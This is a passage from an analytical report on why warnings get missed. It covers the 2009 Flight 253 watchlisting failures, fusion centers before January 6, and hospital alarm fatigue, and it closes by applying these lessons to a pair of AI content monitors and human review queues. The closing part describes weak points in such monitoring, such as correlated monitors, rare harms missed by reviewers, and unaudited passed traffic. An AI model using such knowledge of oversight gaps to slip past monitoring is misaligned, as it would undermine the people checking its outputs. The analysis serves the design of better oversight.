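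On November 18, Abdulmutallab's father, a respected business leader, told US embassy officers in Abuja that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Two days later, the State Department sent a cable about this to intelligence and law enforcement officials. According to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the cable didn't identify the source, so anyone who read only the cable couldn't tell that the warning came from Abdulmutallab's father.

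The State Department also checked whether he had a US visa, but someone had misspelled his name, so the search missed the valid visa he had held since June 2008. A search that allowed for near matches, or one by passport number, would probably have found it, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010).

An NCTC analyst who received the cable searched for "Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab" and got no hits, because no other intelligence report contained the full name. On November 23, the NCTC added him to its broadest database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). A TIDE entry alone didn't subject a passenger to extra checks. To get them, a passenger had to be on the terrorist watchlist, which then held about 400,000 people, and usually on one of its two smaller lists for air travel. Airlines had to give people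 on the Selectee List an extra search and refuse to board anyone on the No Fly List.

Embassy officials recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC's watchlisting office decided the evidence wasn't strong enough for any of the three lists. Under the rules at the time, associating with suspected terrorists didn't qualify someone for the Selectee or No Fly lists unless he had also done something to support terrorism. The analysts didn't think the rules let them give extra weight to his father's report.

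US border officials picked Abdulmutallab out for further questioning, but only on arrival in Detroit. An American officer stationed at the Amsterdam airport could have advised the airline not to board him. That officer never received the State Department's record of the father's concerns because Abdulmutallab wasn't on the watchlist.

### Fourteen points of failure

The Senate Intelligence Committee identified fourteen points of failure. Some would fit in more than one row of this table, but most concern combining information.

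| Type of failure | Points in the committee's list |
|---|---|
| A layer didn't do its own work (2) | The State Department didn't revoke the visa; the National Security Agency (NSA) didn't pursue possible further intelligence |
| Transmission (4) | The CIA didn't send reports to all its relevant offices; it sent out a key report only after the attack; an FBI analyst couldn't open relevant reports; the NSA didn't nominate him for TIDE on the basis of a partial identification |
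| Combining point (7) | Officials left him off the watchlists; a CIA regional division didn't search other databases; a CIA counterterrorism office ran too narrow a name search; CIA analysts didn't connect the reports; NCTC analysts didn't either; the NCTC's watchlisting office didn't look for more evidence; analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen |
| Transmission and combining (1) | Analysts neither connected reports that partly identified him nor made sure that all relevant reports went out |

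The count doesn't measure how much each failure mattered. Correcting the visa search might have been enough to stop him, while another NSA intercept might have gone unread like the others.

The visa check also depended on the watchlist. The State Department could revoke a visa on its own judgment, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to decide who belonged on the list. After the attack, the department's spokesman said that the NCTC was responsible for revoking visas, which it had no authority to do. The visa office, the airline and the officer in Amsterdam all depended on the same watchlist decision, so when that decision was wrong, none of these three layers stopped him.

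### Shared with some analysts, but not all

Blair and Leiter told the Senate that this was a failure to connect and understand intelligence, not a failure to share it. The White House review also found that a lack of information sharing didn't seem to have contributed, because the relevant analysts at the NCTC and the CIA had access to the reports.

After a closed hearing, the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, Feinstein and Bond, said in a statement that CIA material and intercepted communications "never reached the proper places". Two other members, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, argued in a formal disagreement added to the committee's report that the case repeated some of the failures from before the 2001 attacks. Yet they agreed that the CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports.

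The official finding is right about the two main points where warnings were meant to be combined, but it understates the failures in the rest of the system. The FBI analyst couldn't open the reports because her computer profile was set up incorrectly. The committee also thought Yemen specialists outside the CIA and the NCTC might have made the connection if the CIA had sent out its report in time.

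Even at the NCTC, having access to a report meant only that an analyst could find it with the right search, and the report might never appear on anyone's screen. Russell Travers, a deputy director of the NCTC, testified that virtually every intelligence analyst had access to the two key pieces of information. Collins replied that finding them was not the job of thousands of people and asked whose job it was.

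The distinction affects the remedy. The NCTC needed more people and clearer duties if the only problem was connecting reports, but analysts elsewhere needed wider access if reports also failed to arrive. The committee recommended both remedies and asked the CIA to send out counterterrorism reports within two days. A separate panel, chaired by a former deputy director of the CIA, opposed one of the committee's proposals for wider access.

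### Why nobody made the connection

Analysts failed to combine the warnings partly because they searched for what their tasks covered. NCTC, CIA and NSA analysts were focused mainly on possible attacks on Americans inside Yemen, and a Nigerian with a US visa fell outside that focus. The NCTC's daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the others.

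The watchlisting office had a narrow task too. Travers had originally wanted its staff to build a full file on each suspect. About three years before his testimony, the NCTC gave up on this because reports were arriving faster than the staff could research them. The office then mostly processed what other agencies sent, so a weak first report tended to stay weak. Analysts needed more evidence to put Abdulmutallab on the watchlist, but nobody had the job of looking for it.

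Responsibility was also unclear between agencies. Blair testified that "everybody had the dots to connect", but that he hadn't made clear who had the primary duty to connect them. The NCTC told the Senate committee that no single agency carried the whole burden. Each agency could therefore assume that another was following the lead, which is known as diffusion of responsibility. The public reports establish that nobody was responsible for pursuing the lead, but not that any particular analyst ignored it because they assumed someone else was pursuing it.

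The NCTC's work overlapped with the CIA's, but the two were likely to miss the same cases because both were focused on Yemen and both used search tools that worked poorly on scattered data. The overlap would have helped most if they had made different mistakes.

The search tools made a wide search difficult. A search for a full name won't find a report that contains only part of it, unless the software also looks for partial matches. Searching for the shorter form finds those reports but also returns many about other people. Travers had a linguist look up one Arabic name in a Middle Eastern phone book of 500,000 entries, and it appeared 480 times. The al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi had more than 60 known aliases, each with 100 or more possible spellings, so a complete search for him could require over 6,000 versions of his name.

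Other details can narrow the results. Suppose a database lists 500,000 people, of whom one in 500 is called Umar Farouk, one in 50 is Nigerian and one in 20 has a recent link to Yemen. If these details are independent, the name alone matches 1,000 people, name and nationality match 20, and adding the link to Yemen leaves one. They aren't independent in practice; the name may be more common among Nigerians than in the database as a whole, for example. Still, the combination is far more useful than any single detail, and a tool that searches only for names can't use it.

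Lieberman thought the NCTC should be able to search all its databases at once, as Google searches the web. Travers doubted this would have helped. The NCTC could already search many message systems together, but he said such a search wouldn't have found "Umar Farouk". A well-designed query could have found the reports afterwards, when analysts knew what to look for. Searching all 30 networks together would also have mixed foreign intelligence with data about Americans, and Travers considered the unresolved privacy and policy questions a bigger obstacle than the technology.

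### Pursuit teams and longer lists

After the attack, the president ordered the NCTC to follow up terrorism leads thoroughly. It set up pursuit teams, which had about 40 people by March 2010 and didn't have to write regular intelligence reports. They took up small leads, such as an odd phone number or a Nigerian traveling to Yemen, and followed each one until they had nominated someone for the watchlist, the FBI had opened a case, or they had nothing left to follow. The NCTC also planned a group to add information to weak TIDE records. It still lists pursuing threats among its duties.

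These teams gave someone clear responsibility for a lead, but they couldn't pursue every lead. About 10,000 names reached the NCTC's analysts each day. Divided among 40 people, that is 250 names each, or less than two minutes per name in an eight-hour day. Somebody still had to choose which leads to pursue, and one that looked as unimportant as Abdulmutallab's could be passed over again.

The government also changed the watchlisting rules in guidance completed in July 2010. The guidance kept "reasonable suspicion" as the basic standard, so the change was mainly in how analysts applied it. During the revision, Timothy Healy, who ran the center that maintains the watchlist, told senators that his group was considering giving more weight to a single credible source, such as a father talking about his son.

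A more flexible rule puts more names on the watchlist. Before the attack, the NCTC was already adding more than 350 people a day, or about 128,000 a year. Blair and Leiter wrote that the evidence against virtually all of them was far more damning than what the NCTC had connected to Abdulmutallab. A standard low enough to include him on that evidence would also include many people the government knew just as little about.

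GAO reported several effects of the new rules and the other changes made after the attack:

- The number of US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled in the months after the attack, and the number on the Selectee List rose by about 10%.
- The State Department revoked hundreds of visas, and border officials kept hundreds more foreigners on the watchlist off flights to the United States.
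- By May 2010, nominations were arriving faster than the NCTC could process them. It took until October 2011 to clear nearly all of the backlog.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved $15.9 million into its passenger screening program in 2011 so that it could check passengers against more of the watchlist.

Some Americans abroad couldn't board a flight home. GAO also found that no one was routinely assessing whether the changes worked or what they cost overall.

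An airline may mistake an innocent traveler for someone on the list, or an agency may have listed the wrong person. The government reduced the first kind of mistake by taking over passenger matching from the airlines and comparing dates of birth and gender as well as names. But this doesn't help someone an agency has wrongly listed, because the match is then correct.

Healy testified that about 78,000 people had applied for redress because they thought they were on the watchlist, and that 99.3% of them were not, which leaves about 550 who were. His figures don't show how many of those the government had listed by mistake. They also leave out people who never applied, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole list.

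Before the attack, the political pressure had mostly been to shorten the lists. Krouse and Elias (2009), in *Terrorist Watchlist Checks and Air Passenger Prescreening*, noted that earlier controversy had centered on misidentified passengers and diverted flights. Travers said that before that Christmas, nobody had told him the list was too small. After the attack, the pressure reversed. In both periods, officials did not publish how many dangerous people a longer list would catch or how many harmless ones it would add, which are the figures needed to judge the threshold.

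### Signals and noise

The criticism of the NCTC may owe a lot to hindsight. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter made a similar argument about the Japanese attack. She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". In her account, the United States had plenty of signals, but analysts couldn't easily distinguish them from the noise until the attack showed which evidence mattered.

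The volume of reports in 2009 supports a similar defense. On one morning in March 2010, Travers received a briefing book with 1,520 items on 842 pages, which was only a selection of what had come in. Daily conferences discussed the two or three dozen most serious threats, and Abdulmutallab's name never came up. A list of only the reports about him makes the connection look easy because it leaves out the others. The Senate Intelligence Committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

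This is a good defense of analysts who saw an intercept about "Umar Farouk" in October and did nothing, but a weaker one for what happened after November 18. By then the embassy had a full name, a nationality, a destination and a credible witness, so analysts had a specific person to search for. Nobody needed to foresee the plot to check whether he had a visa. How much more they should have done depends on how many similar warnings embassies receive. An intelligence official told Collins that reports from disgruntled relatives come in all the time.

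Connecting the reports also might not have kept him off the plane. Leiter was sure it would have put him on the watchlist, but not necessarily on the No Fly List. If he had been on the Selectee List instead, stopping him would have depended on the extra search in Amsterdam, where the metal detector had missed the explosives.

Blair suggested testing for such gaps before an attack exposed them. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agencies had put almost all their energy into building and linking their systems, and too little into feeding in partial information to see where it went. A tester could plant a partial name in one database and a relative's warning in another, then record whether anyone connected them. The tester could also count how many innocent people an analyst had to check.

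## State and local fusion centers: many reports and little analysis

The NCTC relies mainly on what national agencies collect, but a local police officer may be the first to notice someone filming the back entrance of a power station. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, states and cities set up fusion centers to combine such observations with federal intelligence. By July 2013 the United States had 78 of them, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013).

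A 2012 Senate inquiry found that fusion centers produced many reports of little value. The federal office that handles much of their reporting has faced the opposite criticism. Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, it had information about specific threats but published nothing about them.

### From a patrol officer to a federal reader

State and local governments own and run the centers, where their analysts work alongside federal staff. The federal government supplies much of the money through homeland security grants. It also sponsors security clearances so local analysts can read classified material. GAO reports that the federal government had 288 staff at the centers in 2013, fewer than four per center on average. Most support came from the FBI and from the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

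Suppose an officer questions a man who has been filming the gates of a water plant. The officer writes a suspicious activity report, and an analyst at the fusion center compares it with a national list of behaviors that can precede an attack, such as surveillance or testing a site's security. If the analyst sees a possible link to terrorism, the report goes into a system shared with the FBI, whose local counterterrorism team decides whether to investigate.

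A DHS officer at the center may also write up the same tip as a draft intelligence report and send it to Washington. Reviewers there, including lawyers and privacy staff, decide whether DHS should publish it to other intelligence agencies. A federal analyst could then receive the same tip twice, in two formats and from two departments.

Neither route requires anyone to compare the report about the man at the water plant with similar reports from elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*, an early study for Congress, found little "true fusion" at the centers, which it defined as analyzing different kinds of data together, working out what was missing and then collecting it. Putting agencies in the same building was not enough to achieve this.

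### 610 draft reports

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its inquiry in October 2012. Its staff read every draft intelligence report that DHS officers at the centers had submitted between April 2009 and April 2010. They also surveyed the centers and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts.

| Draft reports over 13 months | Number | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
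| Submitted | 610 | 100% |
| Canceled by reviewers | 188 | 31% |
| Published | 422 | 69% |
| Published, unclassified and related to terrorism | 94 | 15% |

Most of the other published reports concerned ordinary crime, particularly smuggling. Even the 94 on terrorism were often of doubtful use, because DHS published most of them months after receiving the information and more than a quarter appeared to duplicate what the FBI's faster system had already distributed. At most about 70 could therefore have given a federal reader new information, and some of those drew on public websites. One repeated information from a months-old Justice Department press release.

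The cancellations show that the reviewers in Washington did stop many bad reports. One draft described two men in a boat near the Mexican border, where people didn't normally fish. The reviewer who rejected it complained that it had already passed three reviews. Those reviews had added delay without catching a problem that was obvious to the fourth reviewer.

DHS had also recently increased the number of offices that had to approve each draft. Any one of them could hold up a good report, which is the "both must flag" rule applied to publication.

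The officers who wrote the drafts had little reason to be selective. The subcommittee found that DHS didn't evaluate them on the quality of their reports and required only a week of training before they started. An officer who sent ten weak drafts could look more productive than one who spent the same month connecting two good tips.

DHS couldn't say how much the centers had cost. Its estimates of federal support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Some purchases were hard to connect with intelligence. According to Clark's *States Defend Counterterrorism 'Fusion Centers' After Harsh Senate Report*, the San Diego center bought 55 flat-screen televisions and said they were for "open-source monitoring", which meant watching the news. In Arizona, a fire official commuted in a vehicle bought for responding to chemical and biological attacks.

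### Judging the centers by one product

DHS called the inquiry outdated and misleading. It complained that the investigators had used data two to three years old, refused to review important intelligence, and criticized problems that DHS had already fixed, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012). Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, added that the investigators had visited only one center, in Washington, DC, in 2010.

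A more serious objection was that the investigators had judged only one kind of output. Senator Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, faulted them for not reviewing the finished reports that analysts in Washington wrote using the centers' raw information. Police associations pointed out that the centers dealt with all crimes, so a report on drug smuggling could be useful even if it had nothing to do with terrorism. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run the national program for suspicious activity reports, said the centers had helped produce 25,000 of these reports, all fully vetted, in the past year.

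The objection is partly right. The 610 drafts were all the reports of that kind over 13 months, so they are strong evidence of how well this channel worked. They are much weaker evidence about phone calls between analysts, bulletins for local police or help with an investigation. A center might help a county sheriff every week without sending any useful reports to Washington.

But the defenders' figures don't show that the other channels worked better. The 25,000 vetted reports are another count of output, and the figure doesn't show how many were useful. Lieberman also credited the centers with hundreds of tips that had led to FBI investigations. An investigation is closer to a useful result than a report is, though many investigations end without finding a threat.

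Individual successes were hard to attribute too. In 2009 the FBI tracked Najibullah Zazi from Colorado to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. The subcommittee doubted that Colorado's fusion center had contributed much, because a state patrol officer had done most of the tracking credited to the center. Jim Davis, who led the FBI's Denver office at the time, insisted that the center had played a significant role. He knew the case firsthand, but by 2012 he was running the state's public safety department.

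Peter King, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, had said the Senate report painted with "too broad a brush". His committee's staff spent 19 months on a wider review, which included 147 hours of meetings on visits to 32 centers. Their report, released in July 2013, supported the purpose of the fusion center network but concluded that the network wasn't working as cohesively as it should. It called for more analysis of trends across suspicious activity reports and suggested that any state with several centers make one responsible for integrating the others' work.

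The defenders' own review also found a weakness in integration and attributed part of it to federal agencies. DHS and the FBI gave local staff unequal security clearances, and an analyst can't connect a local tip to a federal file she isn't allowed to open. The FBI was also removing analysts and information-sharing tools from the centers.

GAO asked DHS in 2010 for standard measures of the centers' results, and DHS later developed 45. Some count products, while others track whether a product influenced a security decision. The second kind is much more useful but harder to collect, because someone has to find out what the recipient did with the report.

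### One tip that seems to become several

Duplicate reports waste time and can make weak evidence look strong. In circular reporting, a tip passes through several organizations and returns as what looks like independent confirmation. This is the same mistake as counting one source twice in a panel of AI monitors, but it is harder to notice when each copy carries a different agency's name.

Suppose that one in 1,000 people named in tips is planning an attack, and that a certain kind of tip is 20 times as likely to be made about any given planner as about any given harmless person. After one such tip, the chance that the person is planning an attack is about 2%. An analyst who receives that same tip from a fusion center, DHS and the FBI, and treats these as three independent reports, will put the chance at 89%.

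In November 2011, Illinois's fusion center reported that hackers in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and destroyed a pump. I&A repeated the claim in its own reporting, which made it look as if a federal agency had reached the same conclusion. Investigators found no attack. A contractor had logged in legitimately while traveling in Russia, months before the pump failed.

One phone call to the contractor would have been more useful than any number of further reports based on the same login record. The fix is to give each original observation an identifier that every later report must carry, so that a reader can see when three reports rest on one login. This takes some discipline, because an agency that rewrites a tip in its own words may drop the identifier or leave out the origin to protect a source. The State Department's cable about Abdulmutallab also left out its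 source, which in that case made a strong warning look weaker.

### No federal product before January 6

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Many had discussed violence openly online. JURIST (2023) reports that federal agencies had been receiving warnings since at least December 21. The FBI produced two limited raw intelligence documents the night before the attack, and I&A issued no intelligence products.

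All ten federal agencies that GAO examined had identified potential threats of violence, but only the FBI and the Capitol Police had identified threats they considered credible, according to a summary by HSToday. GAO also found that the FBI and I&A hadn't consistently followed their own procedures for processing or sharing what they received.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022) reports that three divisions within I&A had some of the relevant information.

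| Division of I&A | What it had | What it did before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source collectors | Specific threats found online | Messaged one another; one draft report, submitted on January 5, came out on January 8 |
| Counterterrorism Mission Center | Signs that the day might turn violent | Briefed I&A's own leaders |
| Field Operations Division, which posts officers to fusion centers | Enough to consider issuing a report at least three times | Issued none, for reasons the inspector general couldn't establish |

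I&A did email some threat information to its partners in Washington, DC. Sands reports that these messages went to fewer readers than a normal product would have, since an email reaches only the people its sender thinks of. A formal product also commits the agency to a judgment that others can question. The FBI's Washington office relied on informal messages too, and the 2023 report by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the office often played down the threat in them.

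### Why the collectors held back

Six months earlier, I&A had been in trouble for reporting too much. During protests in Portland, Oregon, in the summer of 2020, its staff had collected and distributed intelligence on American journalists. An internal review partly blamed poor training. According to CBS News, the inspector general found that this episode had left collectors "hesitant" to issue reports before January 6.

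Collectors had more reason to avoid improper reports than to avoid missing threats. A collector who reported a journalist's lawful activity could be named in an inquiry, but one who left out a violent post would probably never hear about it again, since most such posts lead to nothing.

Hesitancy may not be the whole explanation. Of the 21 collectors, 16 had less than a year of experience, and I&A hadn't trained them properly. People who don't know the reporting threshold may report too much in one month and too little in another. The collectors also gave their reasons after the attack, when fear of criticism was easier to admit than having misjudged the threat.

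The threshold was unclear. Collectors had to separate real threats from exaggeration, and some dismissed talk of storming the Capitol because they didn't believe anyone could do it. Just Security describes the same assumption in the Senate committee's findings. Federal officials expected violence like that at other protests in Washington since the election, which had been mainly between protesters and counterprotesters. This was a reasonable forecast from recent events, but several agencies shared it and discounted posts about attacking Congress because such posts didn't fit the kind of violence they expected.

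### Judging each threat alone

According to the Senate committee, the FBI dismissed individual threats as not credible and never fully assessed them together. A combined assessment matters because an agency can judge each threat correctly and still misjudge the overall risk that day.

Suppose analysts find 100 violent posts about the same event, each by a different person with a 3% chance of meaning it. Dismissing any one post is right 97% of the time. But if those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person means it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the expected number is three. An office that only assesses whether each post is credible will dismiss all 100 and issue no warning.

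The calculation fails if the posts are copies. A hundred accounts repeating one man's boast may amount to little more than a single 3% risk. The analyst therefore has to trace where the posts came from before adding them up, as with circular reporting.

Repetition means something different when the message is a call to gather. If 100 people share a tip that one man has a bomb, the evidence about the bomb hasn't changed, but if 100,000 people share a call to come to the Capitol armed, the crowd will probably be larger and more dangerous. I&A needed to assess the event as well as the authors, and it could have assessed the event without naming anyone. A report that many people were discussing an armed attack on Congress at a stated time would have raised fewer privacy problems than a set of reports on individuals.

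### Did the centers share their contributors' blind spots?

In the period the Senate inquiry covered, police officers supplied most of the tips, so the reports were mostly about what police officers already look for. DHS staff passed the reports on in bulk, and nothing in the process corrected for what the contributors had overlooked. If a center receives only reports of smuggling, reviewing them more carefully won't reveal a terrorist plot.

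The standard list of suspicious behaviors creates a similar problem. It helps officers report consistently and gives them a reason to ignore someone's religion or appearance. But if every center uses the same list, they will all tend to miss an attack whose preparations aren't on it, and comparing reports from 78 centers won't reveal the gap.

January 6 is a partial exception. The Washington Post later reported that Donell Harvin, who led the intelligence work at the District of Columbia's fusion center, had seen the danger and asked for help from Sena, who ran both the association and the San Francisco area's center. Two days before the attack, Sena held a call with centers from across the country. Harvin recalled that the centers were all worried about the same time and place.

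The centers had probably seen many of the same posts, so their agreement didn't amount to dozens of independent confirmations. But they interpreted the posts differently from the federal agencies, which drew on the same source. Harvin's staff had watched extremist groups in their own city for months and were less inclined than the federal agencies to assume that the next rally would be like the last one.

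Their warning still didn't lead to a federal one. The centers could alert police and hospitals directly, but they couldn't make I&A publish anything, and I&A had no rule requiring it to respond when many centers raised the same concern. Such a rule would be easy to introduce. If, say, ten centers warned of the same event, I&A would have to issue an assessment or record why it had decided not to. The rule would need to count only centers with something of their own to add, because otherwise one widely forwarded bulletin could trigger it.

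### Privacy and the limits of collecting more

More reporting from the centers would harm people who have done nothing wrong. Reviewers canceled 40 of the 610 drafts after raising concerns about civil liberties or privacy. One was about a motorcycle club's leaflet that advised members to be polite when the police stopped them. Others described a Muslim group's reading list and a lecture on parenting at a Muslim center. US law generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech. DHS had still kept some canceled drafts for a year or more, so canceling a report didn't undo all of its effects, as with the gun alert at Kenwood.

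These cases also make the centers' analysis worse. An analyst who must read a report on a parenting lecture has less time for one about explosives. If officers report more readily on Muslims, the database will contain more Muslims, and the next analyst may take this as a sign that Muslims are more dangerous. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* (Dansky, 2012), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued against the committee's defense of the centers after the inquiry.

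However, privacy rules can't fully explain I&A's silence in 2021. They restricted what it could keep about individuals, but it could have issued a general warning about January 6 without keeping information on anyone. Clearer rules might have led to more reporting before January 6 and less in Portland, because staff would have known what they could safely write.

I&A has since made some improvements. In July 2022 the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) confirmed weaknesses in how I&A produced intelligence reports. During the audit, I&A had begun to write new policies, revise its training and upgrade its technology, and the inspector general closed two of the report's four recommendations on publication.

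The integration problem has lasted longer. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), a later staff review of the centers, has its main recommendations under almost the same headings as the 2013 review, including the centers' analysis and their access to federal systems.

In July 2025, news outlets reported that DHS planned to cut I&A from about 1,000 employees to about 275. DHS paused the plan after police organizations and others objected. Fewer federal staff might mean fewer weak reports, but the federal officers at the centers can also explain local tips to Washington. A cut would help only if I&A kept the staff who compare reports and stopped demanding so many of them. A smaller office still judged by the number of its products would have even less time for comparison.

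## Hospital alarms and drug warnings

Counterterrorism and fusion center analysts received more reports than they could study, but nobody measured how the volume affected their judgment. Hospitals offer better evidence, because bedside monitors log every alarm, and prescribing software logs each warning and whether the doctor accepted it. Much of the research on alert fatigue therefore comes from medicine.

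### 2.5 million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco during March 2013. That month, the units treated 461 patients in 77 beds, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

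Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the stored recordings and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Many of the false alarms occurred because the monitor combined its signals poorly. Each patient wore five electrodes, which gave seven views of the heartbeat, called leads. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead clearly showed a heartbeat, but the software didn't make full use of all seven. The bedside screen displayed only two, so if a patient disturbed six leads by brushing their teeth, the nurse might not see the one that still showed a heartbeat.

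Even correct alarms often didn't call for treatment. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who didn't react to the other 156 would usually have been right, but would have learned that this alarm is safe to ignore.

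Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not count the emergencies that nurses missed. The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases. In a case the press reported in 2010, a hospital patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Drug warnings that doctors override

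Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug they order may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor can accept the warning or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that studies have found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Doctors may have good reason to override a drug warning, such as when the patient has taken the drug safely for years, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are careless. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that hospital doctors override more than 90% of allergy warnings and consider most of those overrides appropriate, though they are judging their own decisions.

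Ancker and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centers in and around New York over three and a half years. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so few that the researchers could hardly detect a further decline.

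Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already received about the same patient that year.

These are relative changes. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with a fifth to 9.8%, or 0.49. If the extra reminders cause the decline, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians accept.

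### Overload or distrust

Clinicians might override more alerts because they receive too many at once to sort the useful ones from the rest. Showing fewer alerts at a time should relieve this overload. Or they might have learned that a particular alert is rarely useful. In that case they will go on ignoring it even on a quiet day, so the hospital has to make the alert more accurate.

The data support overload more than the simpler explanation that people stop noticing an alert once they are used to it. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders, and only the response rate for a flu-vaccine reminder started high and then fell, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. However, six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study, the response rate for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35%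 over 36 weeks.

Acceptance of reminders fell as the number of reminders in a visit rose, but it wasn't lower among clinicians who saw more patients in a year. This suggests that the problem is having to sort through many reminders during a visit, rather than being busy in general.

Learned distrust is harder to rule out. The effect of repeated alerts fits this explanation well, but repeats also give clinicians more alerts to sort. In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant described distrust without exhaustion: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

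An alert that is usually worth reading can stay effective for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning about common painkillers that appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these warnings in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a drug, but 40% when the patient had taken one before. They seem to have judged each warning by how much it added to what they already knew.

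In the New York data, low acceptance may also cause some of the repeated reminders. A clinician who overrides a vaccine reminder may see it again at the next visit because the patient still hasn't had the vaccine. Ancker and colleagues observed clinicians without changing the reminders they saw, so they couldn't separate this effect from any effect of repetition on acceptance.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

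Even someone who trusts every alert will miss a larger share of dangerous cases when such cases are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a search task similar to baggage screening. Their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a test in which volunteers searched for the same 20 guns and knives, missing about 20% of them among 40 bags and about 40% among 1,000.

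Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argued that people often see the rare target but press the "nothing there" key out of habit. They let half of their 20 volunteers correct the previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, these volunteers missed 10% of the targets, while the others missed 31%. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained the mistakes of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on each scan.

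*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in which radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images. Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain that difference. The usual explanation, summarized by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on 60 volunteers.

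The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A content reviewer who finds harassment every hour could still be poor at recognizing a biological threat that appears once a year.

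### How a filter changes the reviewer's job

A filter ahead of a human reviewer determines how common harmful cases are in the reviewer's queue, which affects how many of them the reviewer misses. The table shows how large this effect could be for the pair of monitors from the start of the report, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It uses the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment and assumes that reviewers have time to read everything.

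| Queue | Harmful cases | Share harmful | Missed by reviewers | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything monitor A flags | 90 of 10,089 | 0.9% | 30% | 63 |
| Only what both monitors flag | 81 of 181 | 45% | 7% | 75 |

The stricter rule discards nine more harmful conversations before anyone reads them, but reviewers still find 12 more harmful ones. Limited review capacity would widen the gap. Nobody has measured these miss rates for people reading conversations, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

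Automation has the opposite effect if it removes harmful cases and leaves the harmless ones. Suppose software bans the 70 most obvious offenders in the second queue. Reviewers then see 11 harmful cases among 111, or 10%, and those 11 are the harder ones. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, volunteers who couldn't correct their answers missed 10% of targets when half the images contained one and 19% when a tenth did.

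Auditing unflagged traffic is even harder. Monitor A passes about 990,000 conversations a day as harmless, ten of which are harmful. An auditor reading a random sample could work for years without finding one, and might not recognize it as harmful.

### Removing, ranking and delaying alerts

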